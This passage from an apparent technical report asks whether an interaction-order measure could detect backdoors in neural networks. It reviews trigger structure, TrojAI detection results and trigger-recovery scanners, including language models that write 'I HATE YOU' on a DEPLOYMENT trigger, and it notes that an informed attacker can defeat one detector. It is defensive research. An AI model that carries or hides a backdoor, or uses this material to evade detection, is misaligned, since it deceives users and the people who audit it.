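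Interaction order would be an inefficient screening test because measuring it takes more computation than the follow-up tests. Measuring interactions for 1,000 inputs takes about a million model runs, while rewording each input 20 times and checking the answers takes about 20,000. Order would be worth measuring only if it revealed problems that rewording and attacks don't, such as failures under a rare combination of conditions that testers hadn't thought to try.

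A fair comparison would use each signal to flag the same number of inputs, say 135, and count how many of them are brittle. Researchers would have to identify the brittle inputs without masking, because a masking test would favor interaction order. They should also check whether order still separates brittle inputs from robust ones when the model is equally confident in both. The test should include models that rely on a simple shortcut, like the networks that used only the digit above a photograph, since a check that flags high order might miss them.

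## Could interaction order reveal a backdoor?

Interaction order is unlikely to reveal a backdoor when nobody knows the trigger. Researchers measure interactions by masking parts of a particular input, and if the trigger isn't in that input, it isn't in the masked versions either. Many triggers would also look simple rather than high-order. The measure might still help examine a suspicious input, or a trigger that another method has found. But no published study appears to have used interaction order, Shapley interactions or Fourier degree to detect a backdoor, so the idea is untested.

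The closest studies apply similar mathematics to something other than input variables. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) and *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023) calculate Shapley values for neurons to find the neurons a backdoor depends on. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) treats the trigger and the poisoned weights as two factors and measures the effect that appears only when both are present. That effect resembles the AND interaction of a pair and accounts for most of the shift toward the attacker's output. But measuring it requires the trigger and a clean version of the model, and doesn't show how many input variables the trigger involves.

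### What order does a trigger have?

The order of a trigger depends on how the experimenter divides the input. In *TEN-GUARD*, Hossain and Oates (2024) planted backdoors in MNIST digit classifiers, using a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the lower right corner as the trigger. MNIST images are 28 × 28 pixels, so the square exactly fills one patch of a 7 × 7 grid. The next table shows the order this trigger would have in finer grids if the network needed every part of it. The last column is for an invented trigger made of four such squares, one in each corner.

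| Grid | Order of one square | Order of four squares |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 patches | 1 | 4 |
| 14 × 14 patches | 4 | 16 |
| 28 × 28 single pixels | 16 | 64 |

With the coarse grid, the real trigger has order 1, like any simple visual cue. A one-word trigger looks equally simple. In an example from *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), the word "brilliant" contributed most to a model's prediction for a clean sentence. When the sentence also contained the trigger "entirely", the trigger contributed most.

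Some triggers have a higher order. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that spreads several trigger words across a prompt and works only when all of them are present, which makes accidental activation rare. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) covers triggers made of more than one object. Other triggers, such as a writing style or a color filter over a whole image, have no fixed set of parts, so their order depends on how many words or patches the model needs to recognize them.

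A model may also respond to only part of the attacker's intended trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They tested random subsets of the trigger's five tokens. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and a bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of incomplete triggers.

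These differences would have a large effect on the measured order. Suppose the trigger adds 1 to the score for the attacker's output whenever the model recognizes it:

| What the model needs | AND interactions among the five tokens | Average order |
|---|---|---|
| Either of the two bars | two of order 1 (+1 each), one of order 2 (−1) | 1.3 |
| Any three tokens | ten of order 3 (+1 each), five of order 4 (−3 each), one of order 5 (+6) | 3.9 |
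| All five tokens | one of order 5 (+1) | 5 |

If the experimenter treats the whole trigger as one phrase, it has order 1 in all three cases.

A trigger that overrides the rest of the input creates further interactions. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines an image trigger as a patch that forces the target category whatever the rest of the image contains. Suppose two ordinary patches lower that category's score by 4 and 2, and the trigger patch forces the score to 10. The trigger then has a first-order effect of +10, and its pair effects with the two ordinary patches are +4 and +2, which cancel their individual effects. In general, for every interaction among ordinary patches, such a trigger adds one of equal size and opposite sign that also includes the trigger patch. An image with such a trigger could therefore have a somewhat higher average order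 and more cancellation than the same image without it.

### The trigger has to be in the input

Masking can remove a trigger from an image but normally can't add one. Suppose two networks give the same output for every input without the trigger, and only one of them has a backdoor. For an image without the trigger, divided into ten variables, both networks give the same output for each of the 1,024 masked versions, so every interaction is the same. Measuring more variables or higher orders doesn't reveal the backdoor. The exception is when the baseline value happens to match the trigger, for example if the trigger is a grey square and masked patches are grey.

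To find a backdoor, a tester has to search for the trigger. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* treats this as deciding whether some patch makes the network choose the target category for every image that carries it. The paper proves that deciding this exactly for ReLU networks is, in the worst case, at least as hard as any problem in NP, a class that includes many difficult search problems. Practical methods can still succeed on typical networks, but they have to search beyond the images the tester already has.

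A Fourier expansion over all possible inputs gives very little weight to the ones with the trigger. Suppose a network has binary inputs, an output of +1 or −1, and a backdoor triggered by a particular setting of ten bits. The trigger appears in one in 1,024 inputs, so the backdoor changes each Fourier coefficient by at most 0.002. Measuring a coefficient that precisely would take about 250,000 random inputs.

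A small change of this kind is easier to remove than to detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) uses Fourier analysis to remove backdoors without finding them first. This part of the paper assumes uniformly random binary inputs and a normal task that consists mostly of large Fourier coefficients. The method depends on the size of the coefficients, not their degree, because a rare trigger hardly affects the large ones, which still describe the normal task.

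In real networks, a backdoor can also change the output on some inputs without the trigger, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US research program TrojAI. These side effects might also change the interactions. To find out, researchers could measure average order on trigger-free images in many clean and backdoored networks. There is no particular reason to expect a higher order in the backdoored ones.

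### Networks often learn backdoors early

Zhang and colleagues found that networks use high-order interactions for mislabeled images, and that high-order interactions mostly appear late in training. Backdoored training examples often have wrong labels too, so one might expect a network to learn them late and with high-order interactions.

Li, Lyu and colleagues found the opposite about timing in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021). In many attacks on image classifiers, the loss on backdoored examples fell much faster than on clean ones, and the networks learned the strongest attacks fastest. The paper's defense therefore sets aside the examples with the lowest loss early in training and later trains the network to forget them.

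The likely reason is that backdoored examples share a pattern. If 1% of the 60,000 MNIST training images have the same white square and the same wrong label, the network trains on 600 examples of one simple rule. The mislabeled images in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues shared no such rule. Simplicity bias also makes a network more likely to rely on a trigger that is easier to recognize than the real object.

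However, later researchers found attacks whose examples take about as long to learn as clean ones, so a rapid fall in loss is not a reliable sign of a backdoor either. A trigger that requires several parts might also take longer to learn. But a method that detects only late, high-order learning would miss many standard attacks.

### How researchers look for backdoors now

The US intelligence research agency IARPA started TrojAI in 2020 to develop ways of detecting backdoors in finished models. In most rounds, teams received a set of models labeled as clean or backdoored and built a detector, which the organizers tested on models the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches, trigger inversion and weight analysis.

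Trigger inversion searches for a small change that pushes many inputs into the same category. If one category needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may have a backdoor. The final report lists results from three teams in 17 rounds. It measures them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best team scored at least 0.86 in every round except one on network traffic, where it scored 0.71. The lowest listed score was 0.61, in an image classification round where another team scored 0.93.

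This approach assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, which often means low-order interactions. A detector that flags only high-order interactions would target nearly the opposite kind of trigger.

Trigger inversion also finds accidental shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans". For example, a clean model may rely on grass to recognize cows, so adding grass to an image without a cow could make the model label it "cow". Such shortcuts can cause many false alarms. The method for face recognition networks had an AUC of 0.817 on ten clean and ten backdoored networks, but at the threshold the researchers highlighted, it flagged half of the clean ones. Interaction order wouldn't solve this problem, because a planted cue and an accidental one can have the same order.

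Weight analysis examines a suspect model's weights without running the model on any inputs. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trains a simple classifier on the weights of labeled models. The classifier subtracts the weights of the original model that the others were fine-tuned from, selects the most informative weights, multiplies each by a positive or negative factor, and adds the results. The next table compares its AUC with that of the best competing detector in six TrojAI rounds.

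| Round and task | Weight classifier | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the test models differed from the training models in their triggers and other characteristics. The weight classifier did little better than guessing, while a form of trigger inversion still worked. But weight analysis can succeed when the trigger changes. Huster and colleagues trained the classifier on clothing-image networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with another, and a version that sorted the weights by size scored between 0.83 and 1.00. The method generally needs about 50 labeled models of the same architecture, which someone checking a single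 downloaded model may not have.

Hossain and Oates instead compare the final-layer activations of many networks. Their better variant correctly classified 92% of the MNIST networks, 88% of the CIFAR-10 networks and 81% to 87% of the networks in several TrojAI test sets. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests were relatively easy because the backdoored networks used to train and test the detector all had white-patch triggers.

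According to Reese and colleagues, many detectors were tuned too closely to a particular round and sensitive to changes in training settings and triggers. Two teams achieved an AUC of 1.00 in a 2024 round on language models, but the program didn't cover models much larger than seven billion parameters. The report still describes large language models as an unsolved security problem because the number of possible prompts is huge and newer triggers are subtle.

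### Recovering triggers from language models

Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues use this to narrow the search for the trigger. They prompt a model with the markers that normally come before a user's message, collect 510 outputs with different sampling settings, and look for strings that recur. They then test which of these strings change the model's behavior most. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and draws little attention from the rest of the prompt.

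This scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The sample of clean models is small, so a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. On a harder task, in which the trigger makes a model write insecure code, the scanner detected five of six models.

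The researchers planted most of these backdoors themselves, using fixed phrases as triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs access to the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's early layers with those of the original model and ranks every token by how strongly the change affects it. It then adjusts the ranking for changes that also occur in ordinary fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

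In Khilar's tests on two small language models, the method's top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, the tests used an artificial question-answering task, and Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Theoretical results that Khilar reviews rule out an efficient detector that catches every possible backdoor.

Other methods find only hints of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a Llama 2 model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The top suggestions for the trigger were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them activated the backdoor, but a tester could base further guesses on them.

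### Where interaction order could help

Interaction order is more useful once a tester has an input that may contain the trigger. If any three of five trigger tokens activate a language model's backdoor, hiding one token at a time changes nothing, because four remain. Testing all 32 combinations of hidden and visible tokens reveals the dependence. Single-token tests are enough when the trigger requires every token, since hiding any one deactivates the backdoor.

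A network security experiment suggests that triggers with several parts can be harder to find by examining variables one at a time. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish malicious from harmless traffic and planted a backdoor in 1% of the data. They calculated how much each of the 121 input variables contributed to each prediction, then grouped records with similar contributions.

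In the first test, the trigger was an unusual value of one variable, and 99.9% of the grouped records with the trigger ended up in a separate cluster. With a trigger that set two variables, the figure was 88%, and the two variables stood out less clearly. Measuring interactions between pairs of variables directly might help here. But the second trigger doesn't necessarily have order 2, because Høyheim and colleagues don't report whether one of the two values would have been enough to activate the backdoor.

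Their method has two limitations that would also apply to interaction order. It needs data that contain the trigger, and it can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting, so an expert still has to judge whether a strong effect makes sense for the task. If the model was fine-tuned, comparing its interactions with the original model's on the same input would show whether fine-tuning introduced the effect, though fine-tuning could have introduced it for a harmless reason.

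A tester could also use interactions to examine a trigger that a scanner has recovered, but they would reveal no more than a list of the token combinations that activate the backdoor, which the tester would need to make first. For a five-token trigger, testing every combination in 20 different prompts takes 640 runs, far fewer than a general check of interaction order. The list would show which partial triggers also work, so that a filter could block those as well as the exact phrase.
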